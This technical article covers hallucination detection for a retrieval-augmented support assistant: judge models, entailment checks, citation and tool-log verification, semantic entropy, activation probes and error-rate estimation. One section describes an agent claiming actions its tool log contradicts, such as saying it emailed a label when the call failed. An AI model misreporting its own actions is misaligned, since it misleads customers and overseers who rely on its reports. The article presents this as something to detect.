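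A judge's stated confidence helps only a little. Averaged over five kinds of error, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts and in 69% of its wrong ones. The decision models were less overconfident, so Liu and colleagues let the strongest one decide most cases and passed its least confident verdicts to another. On the RAGTruth answers, this raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, higher than gpt-6-sol's, for a few percent of its cost. They chose the share of cases to pass on using the same data, which inflates the result, but choosing it on separate data lowered accuracy by at most about half a point.

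Judges also have biases unrelated to the evidence. vLLM lists a preference for longer answers, a preference for text in the judge's own style, and different verdicts on identical input. A judge that compares two answers may also favour one because of its position. vLLM is arguing for its own alternative and gives no measurements of these biases, but the company can easily test for them. It can submit the same hundred answers twice and count the changed verdicts, or pad some answers with harmless sentences and see whether the scores rise.

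The scores also need testing to see whether correct answers score better than false ones. Cherif ran six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The judge gave nearly all the answers similar scores, and the correct ones scored slightly worse than the false ones. A company that set a threshold on those scores without checking them against some known errors would flag answers more or less at random.

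A more structured procedure can reduce some of these problems. In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier describe one they developed at Datadog. The judge must list every disagreement between the answer and the context, quote both, and label each disagreement as a contradiction or an unsupported claim. If the two quotations agree, the judge can relabel the entry as an agreement. The judge can write the list in any format. A second, smaller model then converts it to a fixed format, and ordinary code uses the result to determine the verdict. For the coffee-machine answer, the list would pair "You have 30 days to return it" with the sentence about the returns form, so an employee could quickly see the problem.

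On RAGTruth, this procedure found 83.3% of the bad answers with a precision of 78.8%. With another company's prompt, the same main model, GPT-4o, found 68.1% with a precision of 90.5%. GPT-4o is old by now, and the exact figures would differ with a current model. Still, changing the procedure cut the share of missed bad answers from about a third to a sixth, but caused more false alarms.

### Unsupported or false?

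Some of a checker's apparent false alarms are really disagreements about what it should flag. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two criteria that people often run together. For an answer *a* and a reference text *R*:

- *a* is unsupported if *R* fails to entail at least one claim in *a*.
- *a* is factually wrong if *R* contradicts at least one claim in *a*, or if at least one specific claim in *a*, such as a date or a name, is untrue.

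The criteria give different results when a correct answer adds something true. If the reference is "14 days" and the answer is "14 days, under a rule that applies across the European Union", only the first criterion flags it.

To see how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues had three small open models each answer 300 general-knowledge questions that came with short reference answers. One person labelled all 900 answers as factually right or wrong, looking facts up where the reference wasn't enough. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, with strong agreement. The researchers then compared these labels with those of automatic checkers. One was a strict entailment model, which called an answer wrong if the probability that the reference entailed it was below 0.5. Others were judge models, each given one prompt about support and another about factual correctness. The table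 shows total errors across all 900 answers.

| Checker | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict entailment model | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, support prompt | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support prompt | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 54 | 58 |

Between 98.3% and 99.4% of the strict entailment model's errors were false alarms, depending on which model had written the answers. It rejected 468 of the 499 answers that the person had accepted. Of the two judges given the same support prompt, GPT-5.4 was almost as strict as the entailment model, and Claude Opus 4.7 was much more lenient. The correctness prompt brought their verdicts close together. In a further test with a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini, a longer and more structured version of the support prompt didn't help, which showed that the change in criterion made the difference.

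These rates don't apply to a support assistant. The references were a few words long, so almost any full sentence went beyond them, whereas a retrieved passage covers much more. When an assistant is supposed to answer only from company documents, it is also correct to flag a true claim that came from the model's memory. Valjakka and colleagues accept this and limit their criticism to tests of factual correctness.

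The appliance company can still confuse unsupported answers with false ones. If an employee reviews a day's flagged answers and marks each true one as a false alarm, the detector will look much worse than it is, and the company may loosen the threshold until the detector no longer catches answers the model gives from memory. The company should first decide whether it wants to find unsupported answers or false ones, and then give the judge and the reviewers the same written rule.

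### Evidence the checker never received

A checker can also fail because part of the evidence is missing from its input. Faujdar and Kadvani tested four lightweight detectors and a combination of two of them on HaluEval, a collection of good answers and deliberately bad ones, using 2,000 test items for each of three tasks. The combination ranked a bad answer below a good one 87.3% of the time on question answering and 74.9% on dialogue. On summaries, the five methods did so between 46.9% and 57.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

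Much of the failure occurred because the entailment model received only the first 800 characters of each document, and half of the documents were longer than 3,458 characters. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised the result from 56.7% to 62.9%. At 3,200 characters, the result fell to 57.7% because most of the inputs were now longer than the model was configured to handle. Cutting the documents into pieces and comparing each sentence of the summary with each piece gave the best result, 68.3%. Summaries were still the hardest task, perhaps because HaluEval's bad summaries contain small changes in long and otherwise accurate text.

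Support answers are shorter than summaries, but the text retrieved for them may be just as long. If the appliance company joins four long chunks into one text and its checker cuts off everything after the first 512 tokens, the checker will flag correct answers as unsupported when they came from the third or fourth chunk. No error message will appear, but the company can detect the problem by moving the supporting chunk from first place to last in a few test cases and checking whether the score changes.

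The same benchmark shows how a single score can be misleading. BERTScore had the highest F1 of the five methods on summaries, 65.8%, because it labelled nearly everything as bad. When half of the items are bad, flagging all of them gives an F1 of about 67%.

### Figures and calculations

Numbers are hard to check because a wrong figure differs so little from the right one, and because many correct figures appear nowhere in the source. Suppose the assistant has the right clause and tells the customer to return the machine by December 8. The date is correct, since it is 14 days after November 24, but no passage contains it. A program that searches the context for each number in the answer will flag the date, and an entailment model that compares the claim with one passage at a time has no passage that supports it.

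Guo and colleagues found that detectors that treat all claims alike miss 43% of errors in calculated figures. Their system sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently. For a claim such as "gross margin was 62.4%", it picks the likely formula from a library of 47, takes the inputs from the tables in the filing, and recalculates the figure, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. On 1,200 financial answers that experts had labelled claim by claim, it reached an F1 of 90.2% on calculated figures, while SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers from the same model, reached 71.3%.

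Even this system caught only 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the right one. When 24 analysts at one firm used it for four weeks, they reported 27 errors it had missed, and 56% of these involved calculations where the search had not returned all the inputs. The analysts could report only what they noticed, so the true number is probably higher. A returns assistant has a much easier task, because it needs only a handful of formulas. A few lines of code can add 14 days to the delivery date and compare the result with the date in the answer.

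Simple pattern matching misses some unsupported claims and flags some supported ones. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained a small model on financial writing and found that it inserted invented amounts into its summaries, often the same ones whatever the source. After further training that included calculation exercises, half of its summaries contained the amount "USD 1011 million". A search for currency symbols followed by numbers finds these amounts, but it misses "debt levels remained stable", which is also a claim about quantities. The rules Li and Liu wrote for such phrases flagged 41.2% of the original model's summaries in one group of documents, mostly because the model had correctly repeated words like "stable" from the source. In a support chat, an unsupported "you still have plenty of time" gives a customer the same false assurance as "30 days", but contains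 no number to check.

### Why a detector's score depends on the test

Vendors usually advertise a detector with one accuracy figure from one public test set. Belikova and Rykov argue that such a figure describes the detector and the test set together, and that the way the errors got into the test set is one of the main reasons. They distinguish three kinds of origin:

| Origin of the errors | How researchers obtain them | Example | Likely distortion |
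|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Collect ordinary model outputs and mark the errors afterwards | RAGTruth | Error types and rates vary with the model and the task |
| Semi-natural | Provoke real errors, for instance by withholding the passage that has the answer | PsiloQA | Too many errors of the provoked kind |
| Synthetic | Write or insert the errors deliberately | HaluEval | The method of writing leaves traces that a detector can use |

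The traces in synthetic sets can be crude. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) examined 15,443 pairs of good and bad answers in PHANTOM, a test set about company filings whose bad answers were written by a language model. The bad answers averaged 76.5 words and the good ones 35.0. A detector could do well on PHANTOM by measuring length alone, but it would then flag the support assistant's most detailed replies. In HaluEval's question-answering and dialogue tasks, the bad answers share more words with the source than the good ones do, because a model wrote them to sound plausible. Faujdar and Kadvani therefore had to treat high overlap as a sign of error, though the opposite rule may well suit real traffic better.

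Biswas and Vernier tested three detection methods on HaluBench, which is partly synthetic, and on RAGTruth, where the errors occurred naturally. All three methods had a lower F1 on RAGTruth. Their own method had the smallest drop, from 84.4% to 81.0%, and the largest drop was from 83.6% to 73.3%. The two sets also differ in subject and in the share of bad answers, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole drop.

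Detectors also miss some kinds of error far more often than others, so their scores depend on the mix of errors in the test set. When Chen, Zhu and Wang generated errors in nine categories, a judge that was right 80.2% of the time overall missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of the errors, depending on the category. It caught small edits more reliably than large rewrites, whereas Guo and colleagues found near misses the hardest to catch. The two results may be compatible, because the studies used different error types and detectors. Chen, Zhu and Wang later raised accuracy to 95.6% with a prompt that separates the verdict from the error type, but that prompt also gives the judge the correct answer, which a company checking live traffic doesn't have.

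The mix of errors in real traffic can differ from the mix in other datasets. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports on a deployed Korean financial chatbot. Specialists inspected 434 of its faulty replies and confirmed 224 hallucinations, about 20% of which contradicted the source. In PHANTOM, by its creators' count, contradictions make up 0.8% of the errors and misrepresentations of the source 81.3%. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but a detector tuned on one collection would have to handle quite different errors in the other.

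Scores for token-level detectors also vary with the scoring rule. One annotator may mark "30" as the error in the coffee-machine answer, another "30 days", and a third the whole sentence. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit the annotators marked and the matching formula.

The appliance company can avoid most of this by testing detectors on its own logs. A detector's score on a few hundred real answers, labelled by people who follow the company's written rule, will predict its performance on the company's traffic better than any published score. The company will need to choose those answers carefully, because unsupported ones are rare.

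### Citations

When an assistant cites its sources, a program can check first whether the cited source exists and then whether it supports the sentence. The first check needs no model, because the program only looks up the cited ID in the logged list of chunks the model received. A reference to "returns-12" fails if that ID is not on the list.

For the support check, the program runs the entailment test again with only the cited chunk as evidence. Suppose the assistant cites the returns form page for its 30-day claim. The page exists, but it doesn't mention a number of days. This second check catches most of the bad citations, since models often cite real pages for claims they made from memory, as Abbas and colleagues found. If the cited chunk doesn't support the sentence but another retrieved chunk does, the answer is fine and only the citation needs correcting.

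Long documents and tables need more precise references. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 23% of citations to table cells pointed to the wrong cell when the software that split the documents had not preserved rows and columns. Once the references were reliable, the analysts strongly preferred a citation to a row and column over one to a paragraph, because they could check it in seconds.

### Statements about the assistant's own actions

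An agent also makes claims that no document can support, such as "I've opened a return for you and emailed the label." The tool log provides the evidence for these claims.

HaluGate, the closest existing tool among these detectors, checks the model's reply against the results of tool calls. In vLLM's example, a lookup returns the Eiffel Tower's construction dates, 1887 to 1889, and its height, 330 metres, but the model writes that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate marks both errors. The same comparison would catch an assistant that misreported the delivery date from an order record.

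A claim to have done something needs a stricter comparison, because the text of the results may not show whether the action took place. The program has to find the matching call and check its arguments, status and time:

| Claim in the reply | Tool log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I've opened a return for your coffee machine" | Return created for the coffee machine, success | Supported |
| "I've opened a return for your coffee machine" | Return created for a kettle in the same order, success | Contradicted |
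| "I've emailed the label" | Email call, failed with an error | Contradicted |
| "I've emailed the label" | No email call | Contradicted, if the log is complete |
| "You'll have the label in your inbox now" | Email call, status "queued" | Not yet supported |

The fourth row differs from a document check. A fact missing from the returns policy may still be true, but if every email the agent sends goes through a logged tool, a missing call means it sent no email. Ordinary code can do most of this comparison, with a language model needed only to find the claims about actions in the reply. A promise such as "a colleague will call you tomorrow" belongs in the same check, because it should correspond to a ticket that an employee will see.

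### When the document is wrong

All of these methods assume the evidence is correct, so the "28 days" copied from last year's policy passes both the entailment check and the citation check. Biswas and Vernier say that their check accepts the context as ground truth. Their prompt reinforces this by calling the context "expert advice" and the reply a "candidate answer". That wording is right for detecting unsupported claims, but it gives the judge no reason to flag a stale document. Better models won't fix this, because even a perfect checker would accept an answer that matches an outdated source.

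A "supported" label can also make people less careful. Guo and colleagues worry that analysts who trust the label will stop checking for themselves. The label means only that the claim agrees with the retrieved source. The appliance company could show its staff a more specific label, such as "matches returns policy, version of January 2025", so that an employee who knows the policy has changed can spot the problem.

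A stale document can sometimes be detected when the search returns both the old and new versions. In that case, Guo and colleagues' system uses the figure from the most recent filing and flags the conflict. A support assistant could do the same with the version dates in its log. If the search returns only the old version, there is no conflict to detect.

Document checks also can't work when the assistant answered without searching, because there is no retrieved text to check against. HaluGate labels such replies as unverified if the question asks for a fact, which is accurate but doesn't separate correct replies from incorrect ones. For that, a detector needs evidence from the model itself, such as how much its answers vary when asked the same question again, or patterns in its internal activity.

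## Detecting likely errors from the model's own signals

When the assistant answers without searching, a detector can use signals from the model itself. It can check how probable the model found each word, ask the model how confident it is, repeat the question and compare the replies, or examine the model's internal activations as it wrote the answer. Most of these signals estimate whether an answer is wrong, not whether a document supports it, so a correct "14 days" recalled from training could pass every check without a supporting document.

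Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have low precision on real traffic if wrong answers are rare.

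### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. Suppose the search missed the clause on opened goods and the model wrote "You have 30 days" with these illustrative probabilities:

| Token | You | have | 30 | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

The probability of the whole answer is the product of the four, about 0.25. Products shrink as answers get longer, so detectors usually average the logarithms over the *N* tokens instead:

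average log-probability = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Here the average is −0.35, equivalent to a probability of 0.71 per token. Perplexity, a common detector score, is *e* raised to the negative of this average, which gives 1.41. A higher perplexity means a less probable answer.

The average has the same weakness as the average over claims in a document check. If the model adds six routine tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the average rises from 0.71 to 0.84, although "30" is as doubtful as before. A low probability can also reflect a choice of words. A model may split the probability between "14 days" and "two weeks" while giving very little to any other period.

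*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) lists further problems with token entropy, a related score that measures how widely probability is spread over possible next tokens. Entropy can be low even when a model is inventing things. It is also low for a well-trained refusal such as "I don't know", so the score can't distinguish a refusal from a confident correct answer. On questions about citations, the signal reversed. A threshold chosen on one mix of questions needs recalibrating for another.

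The model already computes token probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra computation. Some providers don't return them, though. A company that wants to use them later should save them in the trace.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is in its answer, from 0 to 100%. A variant called P(True) is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the "true" token as the score.

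Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well three signals correlated with correctness on 50 graduate-level science questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini. The correlation was 0.21 for stated confidence, 0.19 for P(True) and 0.31 for agreement among repeated samples. All three correlations are weak, and with so few questions, the differences between them could be due to chance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which tested more recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, also found that self-reported confidence didn't reliably separate correct answers from hallucinated ones across model families.

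A company should therefore check the model's calibration on its own labelled answers before it relies on stated confidence.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Assistants usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If the model is guessing, the guesses may vary, and a detector can measure how much. SelfCheckGPT, for example, checks whether other sampled answers contradict the original.

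Comparing wording would treat "14 days" and "two weeks" as different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solved this by measuring variation in meaning. They designed their method to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

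The method first samples several answers to the same question, ten in most of their tests. An entailment model or a general language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Finally, the method computes the entropy of the groups *C*₁ to *C*ₖ:

semantic entropy = −[*P*(*C*₁) ln *P*(*C*₁) + … + *P*(*C*ₖ) ln *P*(*C*ₖ)]

In the standard version, *P*(*C*ᵢ) is the total probability of the samples in group *i*, divided by the total for all groups. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, sets *P*(*C*ᵢ) to the share of samples in group *i*, so it needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well.

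Suppose the appliance company asks its model ten times about returning an opened coffee machine, again without the relevant clause. Seven answers allow 30 days, two allow 14, and one says that opened machines can't be returned. The discrete version gives:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If all ten answers allow 30 days, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. The score of 0.80 suggests that the model is guessing, even though most of the samples agree.

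The grouping step can distort the score. "30 days from delivery" entails "30 days", but the reverse isn't true, so a strict entailment model may put them in different groups. If it splits the group of seven into four and three, the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28, although the language model is no less certain about the number of days. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar mistake, in which the method treated a full date and the year alone as different answers.

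Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy score that ignored meaning. Some of the questions came with passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few errors when given them. The result therefore applies best to answers from memory. The models date from 2023, which matters for the objection discussed below.

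Longer replies take more work to check, because two replies can match on one claim and differ on another. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. For the appliance company, even the simple version with ten samples would add 100,000 replies a day. Using the method only for the 300 or so questions the assistant answers without searching would add 3,000.

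### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and the later layers turn these into probabilities for the next token. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a name is invented.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details while a model is writing. They asked several open models for long answers with many specific facts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information to judge. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations and gave each token in a detail that detail's label.

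The basic probe computes a score for each token from its activations **h**:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. An invented detail may be wrong in only some of its tokens, perhaps just the last digits in "born in 2002", so the later part of training required a high score on at least one token of the detail rather than on all of them.

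At run time, the probe reads activations that the model has already computed, so it adds almost no delay and can flag a detail before the model finishes the sentence. A stronger version also adds small trainable adjustments, called LoRA adapters, to the model. These can change what the model writes, but a penalty during training kept those changes small with little loss of accuracy.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Recall is the share of invented details flagged when the detector also flags 10% of the supported ones.

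| Detector | AUROC, long answers | Recall, long answers | AUROC, short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Basic probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

These rates are per detail, so an answer with ten correct details has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm if the alarms are independent. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production. Labelling errors also limit the results. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

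Obeso and colleagues aimed to detect invented details, not real details in the wrong place or contradictions of a supplied document. This is an additional problem for a support assistant, because "30 days" is an ordinary return period that is wrong for this shop. A web search might not reveal the error either, so the company would have to label its training answers against its own documents.

The company also needs access to the activations, which usually means running an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). If it rents a closed model, it can pass each finished answer through an open model that has a probe. This takes an extra pass through the open model but doesn't require generating the answer repeatedly. When Obeso and colleagues tested probes on text from other models, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on text from the probe's own model.

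### Comparing activations with the evidence

A probe trained on world knowledge doesn't look at the retrieved passages. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, describe a detector that compares the model's activations with those passages. It averages the activations of the eight most informative tokens in the answer to get a vector **a**. A small separate model turns the retrieved text into another vector, which a simple fitted formula converts to the same length, giving **d**. The detector then measures the distance between the two:

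distance = √[(**a** − **d**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**a** − **d**)]

The matrix Σ describes how these differences usually vary, so a deviation in an unusual direction adds more to the distance than an equally large one in a common direction. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the answer. Yu and colleagues used 200 labelled examples to fit the formula, the matrix and the threshold.

On medical questions answered by Llama-3-8B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.942 and took 0.77 milliseconds. A GPT-4o judge had an AUROC of 0.948 but took 5.3 seconds, and SelfCheckGPT with ten samples had an AUROC of 0.871 and took 28.5 seconds. However, Yu and colleagues created the bad cases by replacing the evidence with contradictory text, and real failures are often less obvious.

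A second test included evidence that was on the right topic but incomplete. For HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two documents, the researchers removed one of the two. LatentAudit's AUROC was then 0.82 to 0.86 across four models, compared with about 0.99 for contradicted answers. On the medical questions, AUROC with incomplete evidence was 0.92 to 0.98.

The weaker results matter more for the appliance company, because its search typically fails by retrieving chunks about coffee machines and returns that don't include the clause on opened goods. The paper's classification of such cases is also confusing. In one example, the detector flagged an answer that a therapy reduces mortality, when the evidence stated only that researchers had evaluated the therapy in 100 patients. The paper lists this as a false alarm, but the detector was right under the usual meaning of support.

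LatentAudit works only with open-weight models, and Yu and colleagues tested it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Like the document checks, it assumes that the evidence is correct.

### How far detector rankings carry over

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four main models, using the same generated answers for every detector. The table shows the AUROC of seven of them on retrieval-augmented answers, the task closest to a support assistant's. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM are classifiers that read activations.

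| Detector | What it reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | Repeated samples | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples and their probabilities | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
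| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MIND | Activations | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| PRISM | Activations | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

PRISM was the best detector on Llama-3.1-8B but did worse than perplexity on both Qwen models. MIND was best on the Qwen models and mediocre on Llama-3.1-8B. Only SAPLMA, a fairly simple probe, came first or second on all four models. It had the advantage of training on labelled answers from the same dataset, which a company would have to produce for itself.

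Semantic entropy did poorly here, perhaps because the task produces long answers. Five long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing, so nearly every sample may end up in its own group even when the facts agree. Perplexity did better on all four models and used a fraction of the compute.

Detectors that read activations aren't necessarily better than those that read only text. On Llama-3.2-3B, both groups had a mean AUROC of 0.66 across all tasks. Individual results varied much more widely, from 0.57 to 0.75 for two of the detectors that read activations.

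Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, found an even sharper change in ranking when they tested four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models compressed to run on small devices. On the Llama model, a simple comparison of wording among samples was best (AUROC 0.84) and semantic entropy was worst (0.69). On the Qwen model, semantic entropy was best (0.89). The correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, where −1 would be a complete reversal.

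The scores behind this result are imprecise, and their confidence intervals overlap, because the models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions correctly. Two random rankings of four detectors would also differ at least this much one time in six. Mittal and Mittal call the result a counterexample to the assumption that rankings carry over, not evidence about small models in general. *OpenHalDet* provides better evidence against that assumption.

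The differences arise partly because errors don't look the same inside every model. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes each new one. In Llama and Mistral models, attention tended to be more widely spread in hallucinated answers, while in Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens in such answers attended more to themselves. Their detector was weakest on Qwen3-32B, possibly because that model reasons step by step before answering.

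This is consistent with the successful transfer that Obeso and colleagues reported, because they kept each probe on its original model and gave that model text written by another. Moving a probe to a different model's activations is harder, and a company that changes its model should expect to retrain its probes.

The company should also check the labels in its own tests. On a second dataset, Mittal and Mittal used a common automatic method to label answers as right or wrong, and all four detectors scored close to chance. The method marked about 60% of the answers as right, but models this small usually get under 30% right. The detectors had worked on the first dataset, so wrong labels probably caused the low scores.

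### When the model is wrong every time

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers about the coffee machine wrongly say "30 days", semantic entropy is 0, just as it is when the search finds the clause and all ten correctly say "14 days". *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example with five identical wrong answers, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address errors of this kind.

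Models often give the same wrong answer each time they are sampled. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. In the Llama and Qwen families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

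*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) took three samples per question and found that the share of errors with a dominant repeated answer ranged from 16% to 77%, depending on the model and the dataset. Agreement scores were close to useless for detecting these errors and good for detecting the rest. As the researchers point out, this is partly true by definition, because they used agreement to divide the errors. The gap in detection shrank but didn't disappear when they measured variation in other ways.

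High agreement between a model's samples can be misleading on hard questions. In Ding's main study, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the graduate-level science questions. In 48% of those cases, the answer was wrong. That figure is a poor guide to error rates in a shop's customer service, because the questions were hard and multiple-choice and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Still, a company can't treat 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right.

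A model can even be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the wording of the prompt. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to be truthful and accurate, for instance, its answer for Greenland's national animal changed from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across models and certainty measures, 9% to 43% of the errors produced by realistic prompts had high certainty.

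Training a model to follow instructions can make it more confident in its wrong answers. In Simhi and colleagues' tests of a Mistral model, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 before this training, and about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 afterwards.

Some signals still help when the samples agree. Tan and colleagues tested several detectors separately on the two kinds of error, using four models and two datasets. They trained the probes in this table on one dataset and tested them on the other, which is closer to real use than using the same dataset for both.

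| Detector | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe on the answering model | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| Probes on the answering model and a second model | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.79 to 0.88 |

Every method got worse on self-consistent errors, but the probes remained useful. Simhi and colleagues also found that probes held up better than methods based on certainty. Darshan and colleagues got a similar result with diffusion models, which fill in an answer over many steps. A detector that used only how a single answer formed had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors.

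Token probabilities may also retain some information about errors, if the detector uses more than the chosen token's probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers with a probability of at least 0.95. Agreement among samples was barely better than chance at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final layer, which depends on how the small remaining probability is spread over other tokens, reached 0.69 and 0.73, still too weak to block answers on its own.

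Adding a second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. A company without access to activations can use the second model's token probabilities instead. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model reads the finished answer once, and the detector measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under that model. The paper presents this method as a complement to repeated sampling and doesn't claim it is always better.

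Models don't fail independently, though. In an exploratory comparison, Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Shared errors are a particular risk for the appliance company, because outside models weren't trained on its returns policy. If the retrieved text lacks the necessary clause, a second model may well produce "30 days" too, and the match would make the wrong answer look more reliable. For questions that depend on private documents, the company would do better to check whether the search found the clause than to get a second model's answer.

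## Estimating the true error rate in live traffic

Because every detector misses some bad answers and flags some good ones, the share of answers it flags isn't the share that are unsupported. Suppose 4% of the appliance company's 10,000 daily answers are unsupported, and its current detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
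| Unsupported | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Supported | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| All answers | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 8% of the answers, which is twice the true rate, and only 320 of the 800 flags are right.

The flag rate also understates improvement. If the company fixed its documents and only 1% of answers were unsupported, the detector would still flag 5.75% of all answers. The share of unsupported answers would fall by three quarters, but the flag rate would fall by little more than one quarter.

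Changing the detector can change the flag rate much more than changing the assistant can. Liu and colleagues measured the error rates of two equally accurate judge models, pplx and gpt-6-sol. At those error rates, pplx would flag about 6% of this traffic and gpt-6-sol about 31%.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

If the company knows its detector's recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, it can work backwards from the flag rate *q* to the share of unsupported answers *u*. The flags come from two groups, the bad answers that the detector catches and the good ones that it wrongly flags:

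*q* = *uR* + (1 − *u*)*F* = *F* + *u*(*R* − *F*)

Solving for *u* gives:

*u* = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

In the example, this gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04, the correct 4%. Subtracting *F* removes the flags that the detector would produce even if every answer were good. Dividing by *R* − *F* then corrects for the bad answers it misses.

The result depends heavily on the assumed false positive rate. The table uses the same 800 flags each time.

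| Assumed recall | Assumed false positive rate | Estimated share unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 70% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 3% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 9% | −1.4% |

An error of ten points in recall changes the estimate by about half a point, but an error of two points in the false positive rate can cut the estimate to a third. At a false positive rate of 7%, the formula attributes about 690 of the 800 flags to good answers and 110 to bad ones. The estimate in the last row is negative, which is impossible, so the company would know that a false positive rate of 9% is too high for its traffic.

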